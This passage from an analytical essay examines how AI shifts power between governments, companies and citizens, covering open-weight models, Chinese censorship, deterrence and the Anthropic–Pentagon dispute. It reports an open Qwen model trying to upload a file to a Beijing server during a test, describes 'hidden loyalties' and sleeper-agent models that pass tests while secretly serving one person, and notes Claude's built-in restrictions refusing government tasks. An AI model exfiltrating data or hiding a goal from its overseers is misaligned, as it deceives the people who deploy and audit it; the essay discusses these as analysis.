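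Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. A person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Users lost access to only two models. Anthropic's older models stayed online, as did the models from OpenAI and Google, so the easiest fallback was another American model. A government trying to silence its critics would probably restrict those models too.

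### Who switched to a Chinese model

Within days of the order, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of a new model, GLM-5.2. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the company advertised it with an obvious reference to Fable, writing that advanced AI "should not belong to only a few people".

The best evidence about who took up the offer comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned online article, compares each company's share of the traffic before and during the withdrawal. The order came in the middle of the second week shown here.

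| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The article concludes that Z.ai mainly took the share that Anthropic lost. The figures don't support this very well. MiniMax, a Chinese company that nobody had banned, lost 4.3 percentage points after the second week, more than Anthropic's 3.1. Total traffic was also growing, so Anthropic's fell by only 0.32 trillion tokens a week, while Z.ai's reached about 2.1 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to Z.ai, those tokens would make up only about 15 per cent of Z.ai's traffic. Price gave developers another reason to try a new model that week. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable and $4.40 from GLM-5.2,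 according to Fortune (2026).

Gordon notes that Chinese companies already held the top four places on OpenRouter before the withdrawal could have had much effect. They held the top five in mid-July, after Fable had returned. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributes this mostly to cost.

Some users probably did switch because of the order. Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters on 2 July, quote experts who thought the American restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One of them expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some work to the Chinese model and keep the rest where it was. Another said that large companies usually take several months to change AI systems, so most could not have moved in nineteen days.

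OpenRouter is an American company, and its customers don't run the models themselves. The US government could order it to drop GLM-5.2, much as it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable. The traffic therefore shows that people will use a foreign model, but it doesn't show that they had one their government couldn't cut off. Anyone who downloaded the weights and ran them privately would not appear in these figures. None of these accounts describes a journalist or activist who turned to a Chinese model because of the order.

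### Kimi K3 and the limits of a ban

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on important tests. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. In an assessment made with Britain, NIST, the US standards agency, still placed the model behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. Within two weeks of the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack and partly to protect America's lead.

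Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that Washington had no legal tool for controlling already-published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that a company's power to cut people off comes from its contract with them. Someone who has downloaded a model has no such contract, so no one company can cut off all the model's users.

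A government could still do a lot to limit the use of K3. Running K3 takes at least 18 data-centre chips, so nearly everyone who uses it relies on a company that has them. A law against hosting Chinese models would close those services in the United States, but not abroad. A university with its own servers could keep K3 running secretly, at some legal risk. A lone activist would be left with a smaller model on a laptop, which could help translate letters or search files but would be much less capable than K3.

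### Two answers to Kimi

Microsoft published the industry letter on 24 July, a week after K3, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Besides warning about "single points of failure", the signatories argue that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If the weights are public, many independent teams can look for faults and test the safeguards. Customers can also keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

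The letter doesn't mention Fable, and Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it doesn't mention China or Moonshot either. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open models, and considers the fear of such restrictions reasonable after what happened to Fable.

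The June order is better evidence for the signatories than anything in their letter. A single official decision made Fable fail for everyone, without a malfunction or a hack. But the letter is about businesses and American competitiveness, and doesn't cover how a citizen might resist a government. Several signatories also profit from open models, because companies that run their own AI need to buy or rent chips.

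Amodei replied three days later. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether it publishes them. Anthropic's text of the reply proposes three measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one
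- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei is right that publishing K3 doesn't change what a Chinese security ministry can run in private, but his reply doesn't address the danger Anthropic had faced six weeks earlier, when a democratic government withdrew a model without giving reasons. In June the company had accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. That position is sound as long as the government follows its own laws.

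If his first measure, chip controls, holds back Moonshot and Z.ai, the models they publish will also be weaker, and so less useful as a foreign fallback. Amodei could reply that this is a small loss compared with giving China's government better tools for repression. People who want the fallback, however, are worried about their own government.

### Theodore Hall's fear of a monopoly

A rival could check a tyrant by deterring it from using force abroad, supplying tools to its opponents, or exposing what it does at home. Deterrence has the longest history of the three.

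Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old physicist when he joined Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory designing the atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 he was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In a statement printed in Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's *Bombshell* (1997), he said he had feared that an American monopoly of atomic weapons would be dangerous if a depression followed the war. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but thought his younger self had been right in essence.

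Klaus Fuchs, a more senior physicist, also gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which they could compare with Hall's. The Americans had to stop every leak and missed at least these two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so the spying shortened the American monopoly by two or three years.

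Nobody can show what would have happened in those years. The United States did not use atomic weapons in the Korean War, but it had several reasons for holding back besides the Soviets' few bombs. Hall's fear was still sensible, because a country with no rival can attack others at little risk, and he couldn't know who would be governing America in ten years.

The bomb did nothing to help people under Soviet rule. The population of Stalin's labour camps and colonies peaked at about 2.5 million in the early 1950s, after the test. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments did not intervene, partly because they feared a nuclear war. The bomb was meant to restrain the United States, but it also protected the Soviet government from outside interference when that government repressed people in its own sphere.

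### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the other two have run Google and the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

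1. A state sees a rival trying to build AI that would let it dominate everyone else.
2. The state expects to suffer whether the rival succeeds or loses control of the AI.
3. It therefore sabotages the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and, in the last resort, bombing data centres.
4. Because every state expects this response, none makes the attempt.

One rival would be enough for this, so it is a best-shot defence. Whether the threat is believable depends on what the rival can see. Let D be the harm it would suffer from being dominated, p its estimate of the chance that the project will lead to that, h the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the cost of a conflict that follows. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

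p × h × D > C

With invented values of D = 100, h = 0.5 and C = 10, the rival attacks if it thinks p is above 20 per cent. Suppose the true figure is 50 per cent, but the other state hides the work so well that the rival puts it at 10 per cent. The rival does nothing, and the deterrent fails. If an ordinary data centre looks suspicious enough for the rival to estimate 30 per cent, the rival attacks it needlessly.

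The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A better training method may not show up on a satellite photograph the way a missile silo does. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticise the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but this plan has states attacking a programme in peacetime, which could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Sabotage may also only delay the developer if it has copies of its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information. That is true, but the plan relies more on luck when the two sides can see less.

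Even if the plan works, it protects states from one another. A government that uses AI only to watch its own citizens doesn't threaten other states' survival, so they have little reason to risk a war over it. The indirect benefit may be larger, because as long as no single power dominates the world, exiles have somewhere to go and groups like Citizen Lab have somewhere to work.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan doesn't support open weights either, because it also calls for states to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hall gave his secrets to one government, which still needed reactors and years of work to make a bomb, while a company that publishes weights gives them to everyone with enough chips to run them.

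Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended wide access to advanced AI as a balance of power. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that strategists spent careers working out how to keep a stable balance between two countries, and that wide access would involve 8.3 billion players. Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats. Deterrence requires each side to know whom to punish for an attack.

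### Tools from abroad

Rival states have supplied tools to dissidents before. In the 1980s the CIA secretly funded printing equipment for Solidarity, the Polish trade union. The equipment helped an existing movement, since the union had around ten million members before the Polish government banned it.

Open weights are easier to supply than printing presses, because nobody has to smuggle them to each group. People can also keep using them if the supplier no longer wants to help. China's government is on good terms with Iran's, but it can't take back a model that an Iranian dissident has downloaded. But a dissident's government can download the same models, as Mali's intelligence service very probably did with those behind Lakana 360.

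China is the hardest test of the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so the best models a Chinese dissident can easily obtain are those published by Chinese companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that this worries the Communist Party. People must pass several layers of identity checks to go online and use the large platforms, so the police could probably trace any attempt to reach many people. A model on her laptop might help a dissident read and write in private, which is worth having, but she would be exposed as soon as she tried to organise anyone.

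### What Chinese models leave out

A dissident who does use a Chinese model has to deal with censorship at two levels. A company that runs a chatbot can add filters that block certain questions or delete certain answers. Those filters stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. But developers also train models to avoid some subjects, and that training is in the weights. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, researchers found such censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that they ran themselves.

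A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. CEIAS's survey of the research found subtler problems when Chinese models did answer. Their replies on sensitive subjects were shorter, and they disputed the question, left out important facts or made things up.

How often this happens depends a great deal on the subject and the language:

- **False claims about Taiwan and other subjects.** Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, gave five Chinese chatbots prompts based on false stories that Beijing promotes. In English and Mandarin, they failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time.
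- **Party talking points.** TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports on a US government test in which DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones. In a later test, NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.
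- **The war in Ukraine.** StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, describes an audit that put seven questions to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

The 60 per cent figure comes from questions chosen to trigger the problem, so it doesn't mean that Chinese models are wrong about most things. A Venezuelan working in Spanish on her country's election would probably notice very little. A Uyghur exile asking about Xinjiang in Chinese would meet the censorship constantly, and so would a Chinese dissident, who may have the fewest alternatives.

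Some tasks are also safer than the ones in these tests, which required models to answer from their own knowledge. A journalist who has a model translate a document still has the original and can ask someone to check a doubtful passage. If she asks it for a history of a protest movement, she may never learn what it left out.

Insecure code is another risk. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, and about 27 per cent when the request mentioned a system in Tibet. An activist who asks the model for a secure messaging tool and explains whom it is for could therefore get a less secure one. Open models can also misbehave as agents. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere saw an open Qwen model try to upload a file to a server in Beijing during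 a test. Disconnecting the computer from the internet prevents such uploads, but it also rules out much of what an agent is useful for.

Because the weights are open, other people can retrain a model to remove some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had further trained on questions about roughly 300 censored topics. In July 2026 researchers at CTGT, an AI company, used distillation, training smaller "student" models on the outputs of Chinese ones. They compared the answers to 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the method can remove censorship, but that the student models scored far below Kimi in tests of financial reasoning.

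Retraining works best against refusals, because it's easy to test whether the model now answers. It's harder to remove a slant that nobody has thought to test for. If the developer left reports of a massacre out of the original training data, someone has to supply the missing facts even after the model stops refusing to discuss it. An exile organisation could do that for the subjects it knows best and share the corrected model with its members.

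### When the publisher stops

China publishes models for its own benefit, not to help foreign dissidents. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a way to make up for a shortage of computing power, because developers worldwide improve the models at no cost to China. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers tune their products. One Chinese law professor they cite expects countries that adopt the models to also accept China's technical standards, an approach the professor calls "using technology to carry rules".

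Companies have their own interests too. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. On 16 November it released Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that Alibaba promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. The reason is probably the one Webster gives for the 3.6 decision, that Alibaba owns a large cloud business and wants customers to use its servers.

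People who already had Qwen3.8-Max could keep using it after Alibaba's decision, but they would need a different publisher to keep up with newer models. Moonshot was one option, having released the weights of its own newest model twelve days earlier.

Having several publishers protects well against companies' own decisions to close their models, but not against an order from the Chinese government. If four Chinese publishers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of closing their best models next year, the chance that all four do so is 0.3^4, or less than 1 per cent. A further 20 per cent chance that the government forbids all of them to publish would raise the chance of losing all four to about 21 per cent.

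The Chinese government could order companies to stop publishing their models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry was considering export controls on AI models, including open ones. One Chinese scholar has proposed three tiers, in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for advanced ones, and would in principle keep the most sensitive ones in China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found at the time that officials had not decided anything. Webster has no doubt that they could stop releases if they wanted to.

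Washington and Beijing might also both restrict open models without coordinating. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, observed in July that both had signalled plans to do so. A cyberattack carried out with a Chinese model would give both a reason to act in the same month. If they did, people who rely on the rivalry between the two governments to keep open models available could no longer count on it.

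### Exposing the abuse

A rival state has spies, broadcasters and a strong motive to publicise a tyrant's crimes. Its exposures can also affect repression inside the tyrant's country, which deterrence can't. During the Cold War, Soviet newspapers and radio reported racial segregation in the United States at length, hoping to win over Africa and Asia. In 1952 the US Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, arguing that discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The historian Mary Dudziak, in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), treats this foreign embarrassment as one cause of the government's support for civil rights.

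The Soviet government was far more repressive than the American one, yet its reports on American racism still had an effect. Most of what they described was true, and anyone could check it. The United States wanted the good opinion of the countries that were listening. It also had an independent court, and Black Americans had spent decades organising and bringing cases to it. None of these conditions has held inside China for American accusations about the mass detention of Uyghurs, and no court there has tried an official for the detentions.

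People also have good reason to distrust what a rival publishes, and AI makes forged evidence easier to produce. An open model could help a newspaper search a foreign government's leaks for contradictions and for the names of people who might confirm what the leaks say. The newspaper would still have to reach those people, and some would have to be willing to talk.

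## When soldiers and officials can be replaced by AI

The rulers in the earlier cases all relied on other people. Fujimori needed a majority in Congress, Maduro needed soldiers who would stay loyal after the tally sheets came out, and the Hungarian police needed officers to issue fines from photographs. Exposing an abuse can hurt a ruler because some of these people may stop cooperating. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, asks what would happen if AI could do these people's jobs.

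They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No army has robots like that yet. The researchers describe three ways in which such AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power:

- **Loyal workforces.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. This could happen without an open demand for it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
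- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone who controls the training makes a system that behaves lawfully in tests but secretly serves that person. A chief executive whose engineers are themselves AI systems could have each generation build the loyalty into the next. Researchers have already made small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have the strongest models and nobody else does. They could use them to design weapons, find gaps in the constitution, or hack into machines that the army already has.

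Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI requires institutions to adopt it, which can take much longer than building it. A ministry could probably replace its clerks well before an army replaced its infantry, because clerks already do most of their work on computers. Forethought expects loyal AI in government offices to make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier, even if every soldier is still human.

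### How exposure turns into pressure

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The coup was public, so nobody had to expose it. The elected government fled and supported a general strike, which cut off trains, water and electricity. Many senior officials refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank wouldn't release money to him. He gave up after four days.

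When the abuse is secret, someone has to reveal it first, but the pressure on the ruler works in much the same way:

1. A soldier, clerk or engineer sees the order and tells someone outside.
2. The public learns of it. So do the people the ruler depends on, who also learn that their colleagues know.
3. Some of them refuse orders, go on strike or change sides.
4. The ruler no longer has enough people to carry out the plan.

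Automation makes a warning less likely because fewer people see the order. Suppose a plan to arrest the opposition involves 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of warning someone. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. If ten technicians and a set of AI systems can do the same work, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

The third step still happens, since officials can refuse to work for a ruler who doesn't need them. But it may no longer lead to the fourth. Suppose one machine can do the work of one soldier, and a ruler has 50,000 soldiers and needs 10,000 to hold the capital.

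| Machines | Share of soldiers who must refuse to stop the ruler |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 80% |
| 5,000 | More than 90% |
| 9,000 | More than 98% |
| 10,000 | Impossible, even if all refuse |

The ruler therefore doesn't have to automate the whole army. A machine force a fifth of the army's size can hold the capital even if every soldier leaves. The machines would still need electricity, repairs and ammunition, so a strike by power workers might have some effect. Forethought worries that AI would eventually do those jobs too.

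Forethought also points out that a successful coup leader could replace the people who helped. Today a general who backs a coup can expect a share of power because the new ruler still needs an army. If machines can do the army's work, the general may lose everything after the coup. Even an ambitious general therefore has a selfish reason to object to the machines, just as the untouched group in Weingast's model has a reason to resist if it thinks it will be next.

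### Sharing the capabilities

Forethought's remedy depends on more than one defender, but it doesn't involve giving everyone the strongest models. Forethought says developers should share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should also put rules against helping with coups into their models and their contracts with governments.

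The choice of parties would have to depend on the capability. The table gives one possible division and covers whether publishing the weights would help.

| Capability | Who might share it | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and legal analysis | Parliament, courts, opposition parties, the press | Large benefit, since none of them would need a company's permission |
| AI research | Rival developers, government evaluators | Some benefit, but only to groups with enough chips |
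| Hacking | Agencies and companies that maintain important software | Faster repairs, but also more attackers |
| Military planning and control | Separate commands, with several suppliers | Little benefit to citizens, who have no forces to direct |

The case for open weights is therefore strongest when AI is used for strategy. If a president's advisers use AI to look for a legal way to postpone an election, the opposition's lawyers need a model that can find the same loophole. A model a few months behind the best one might well be good enough. It would be less adequate if the president's allies used AI to speed up AI research, because their lead could grow from months to the equivalent of years.

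Open weights also make hidden loyalties somewhat easier to detect, because outsiders can test a published model without the developer's involvement. But Forethought wants auditors to also examine the training data and code, which companies often keep private even when they publish weights. An army is also unlikely to publish the model that controls its drones.

Forethought wants developers to keep models without guardrails away from anyone unauthorised, including the developers' own senior executives. Releasing a model's weights openly conflicts with this security measure, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the guardrails.

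### Anthropic's refusal

Forethought's advice about government contracts faced a hard test in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

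Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and fires without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. It dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government work, or might use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military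 contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

Anthropic gave a practical reason for each limit. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. If that is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still allow much of that surveillance.

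The department's supporters say a private company shouldn't have this kind of influence. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for exceptions to the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for an answer.

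This is a good reason for an army to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The district court in California granted a preliminary injunction that month (reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and ruled for the company in August. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

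| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk defined by the law | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two judges to one |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the department considered essential |
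| View of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Claude's restrictions might stop it from working as needed |

The courts' accounts of the technology can both be true, though their conclusions are harder to reconcile. The California court found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Such restrictions can make a model refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing. In the one refusal that the California court describes in detail, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

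The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording to say, "I think we are very close here."

The August order permanently blocked the measures before that court but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The order didn't remove the separate designation before the D.C. Circuit. Michael insisted afterwards that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

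On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

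### Why one refusal is weaker than one exposure

Suppose four companies can each supply a capable model, and a government asks all of them to help with an abuse. Each company has an independent 50 per cent chance of acting on its conscience. If that means telling the public, the chance that at least one company does is 94 per cent (1 − 0.5^4). If it means refusing to supply the model, all four must refuse to deny the government a model, and the chance of that is 6 per cent (0.5^4).

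Exposure is what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good, because one company that speaks up can inform the whole country. Refusal is a weakest-link good: it fails if even one company agrees, since that company can supply the whole government. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned his other suppliers.

Punishing one company also affects the rest. If the treatment of Anthropic lowered each of the four companies' chance of acting from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one would expose the abuse would fall from 94 to 59 per cent. The chance that all four would refuse would fall to less than 0.2 per cent.

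The Pentagon kept its access to Claude while replacing it. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work away from Anthropic by October.

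This case shows only that a supplier's refusal can't keep capable AI from a government that has alternatives. It doesn't show that another company agreed to the two uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" of their own, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any model for mass surveillance of Americans.

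Anthropic's refusal had more effect by making the department's demands public. The lawsuit also revealed emails and draft terms that would otherwise have stayed private. The dispute gave people inside rival companies a chance to object too, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Open weights help people who want to expose an abuse, but they also make a company's refusal to supply the government less effective. Even if every American company with a closed model refused, the Pentagon could run a capable open model on its own computers. Given the current gap between open and closed models, this would set it back about three months. Forethought's advice to buy from several providers has a similar drawback. It would make it harder for one supplier to plant a hidden loyalty in the whole army, but easier for the government to replace a supplier that objects.

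Soldiers have more power to refuse than companies do, because a ruler needs so many of them. An officer can replace one private who won't fire on a crowd, but may not find replacements for a whole division. AI takes away that advantage, since anyone with enough robots can load another copy of the software.

AI systems could also refuse orders. If developers train a robot army to reject illegal ones, every robot may refuse the same order, undeterred by the threat of a court martial. But copies of the same system may also all obey, whereas among 1,000 human soldiers, a few will usually have doubts. Whoever writes the robots' rules therefore has great influence over whether the army can take part in a coup. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes rules that require refusal harder to defend in the United States, because the court accepted that restrictions built into Claude could count as a security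 risk.

### Machines that accuse the wrong people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI gives rulers such reliable control. They accept that it lets rulers repress people with fewer resources in the short run, but they identify a weakness in any system that predicts who is dangerous. Somebody has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the police act. A lower threshold catches opponents whom a higher one would miss, but it also catches more innocent people, who may turn against the government.

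The problem is severe because real organisers are rare. Suppose a country of 10 million has 1,000 of them:

| Setting | Organisers caught | Innocent people accused | Organisers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 90%, wrongly accuses 1% | 900 | About 100,000 | 100 |
| High threshold: catches 50%, wrongly accuses 0.01% | 500 | About 1,000 | 500 |

At the low threshold, more than 99 of every 100 people accused are innocent. Better software would improve both rows, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can't remove the choice. Citizens adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. Governments therefore swing between harsh enforcement and sudden retreats.

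One example is the end of China's "zero-Covid" policy. Local officials had enforced lockdowns for almost three years when protests spread across the country in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, so the police had no forbidden words to object to. On 7 December, with the economy also under strain, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

The example shows that an authoritarian government may back down when its controls anger too many people. But the Communist Party could abandon this health policy without giving up power. People also had to enforce the policy, and their exhaustion was part of its burden. In Forethought's scenario, a ruler could keep the threshold low because machines would deal with the 100,000 people wrongly accused and anyone who protested. Loyal AI would also have no career reasons to falsify local figures.

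Automation wouldn't eliminate the errors, but it would make many of them less harmful to the ruler. Others would still do the ruler direct damage, such as arresting the engineers who maintain the system's data centres or mistaking a loyal regiment for rebels. As long as soldiers, engineers and taxpayers are hard to replace, the dilemma gives the public real protection.

Anastasopoulos and Lian urge democrats to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything. A single technician could help by leaking a system's error rate, which might show people that the police miss half of what they are looking for. An open model could help a researcher abroad test similar software. If the system turned out to be accurate, though, publishing the result would frighten people more.

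### Whether better hacking makes coups easier

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Hacking might achieve that without any battalions, for example by cutting an army's communications for one night. In April 2026, people who study AI policy asked whether this had become more realistic, because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own.

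A small group with such a model could attempt attacks that once required a large team of specialists, so fewer people would know about the plot and be able to betray it. As open models catch up, its members wouldn't need to work at an AI company. The open model that built attacks on the Firefox browser is an early sign of this.

Taking over a country is much harder than hacking a browser. The plotters would need flaws in many military systems at once, and some of those systems aren't connected to the internet. They would also have to start governing the next morning, which is when Kapp's troubles began. The most worrying scenario, in which hackers seize control of a robot army, is possible only once such an army exists. For now, a model like Mythos is more likely to help plotters cause confusion than to replace the soldiers and officials they would need afterwards.

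Anthropic's response resembled Forethought's advice on sharing. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. These repairs protect people who will never use Mythos. But the project let one company decide whose software was important enough to receive help first, and that company may not choose a court, parliament or opposition party.

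### Before and after automation

A lone defender is probably worth much more while rulers still depend on people. Suppose a journalist's work raises the chance of exposing an abuse from 40 to 50 per cent. If exposure leads to a remedy 30 per cent of the time, that work adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a remedy. If replacing soldiers and officials with AI has cut that 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the same work adds only 0.1 of a percentage point.

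The comparison could understate the later journalist's effect, since he or she may be the only person left who can find anything out. But even if the journalist raised the chance of exposure from 5 to 50 per cent, the chance of a remedy would rise by less than half a percentage point.

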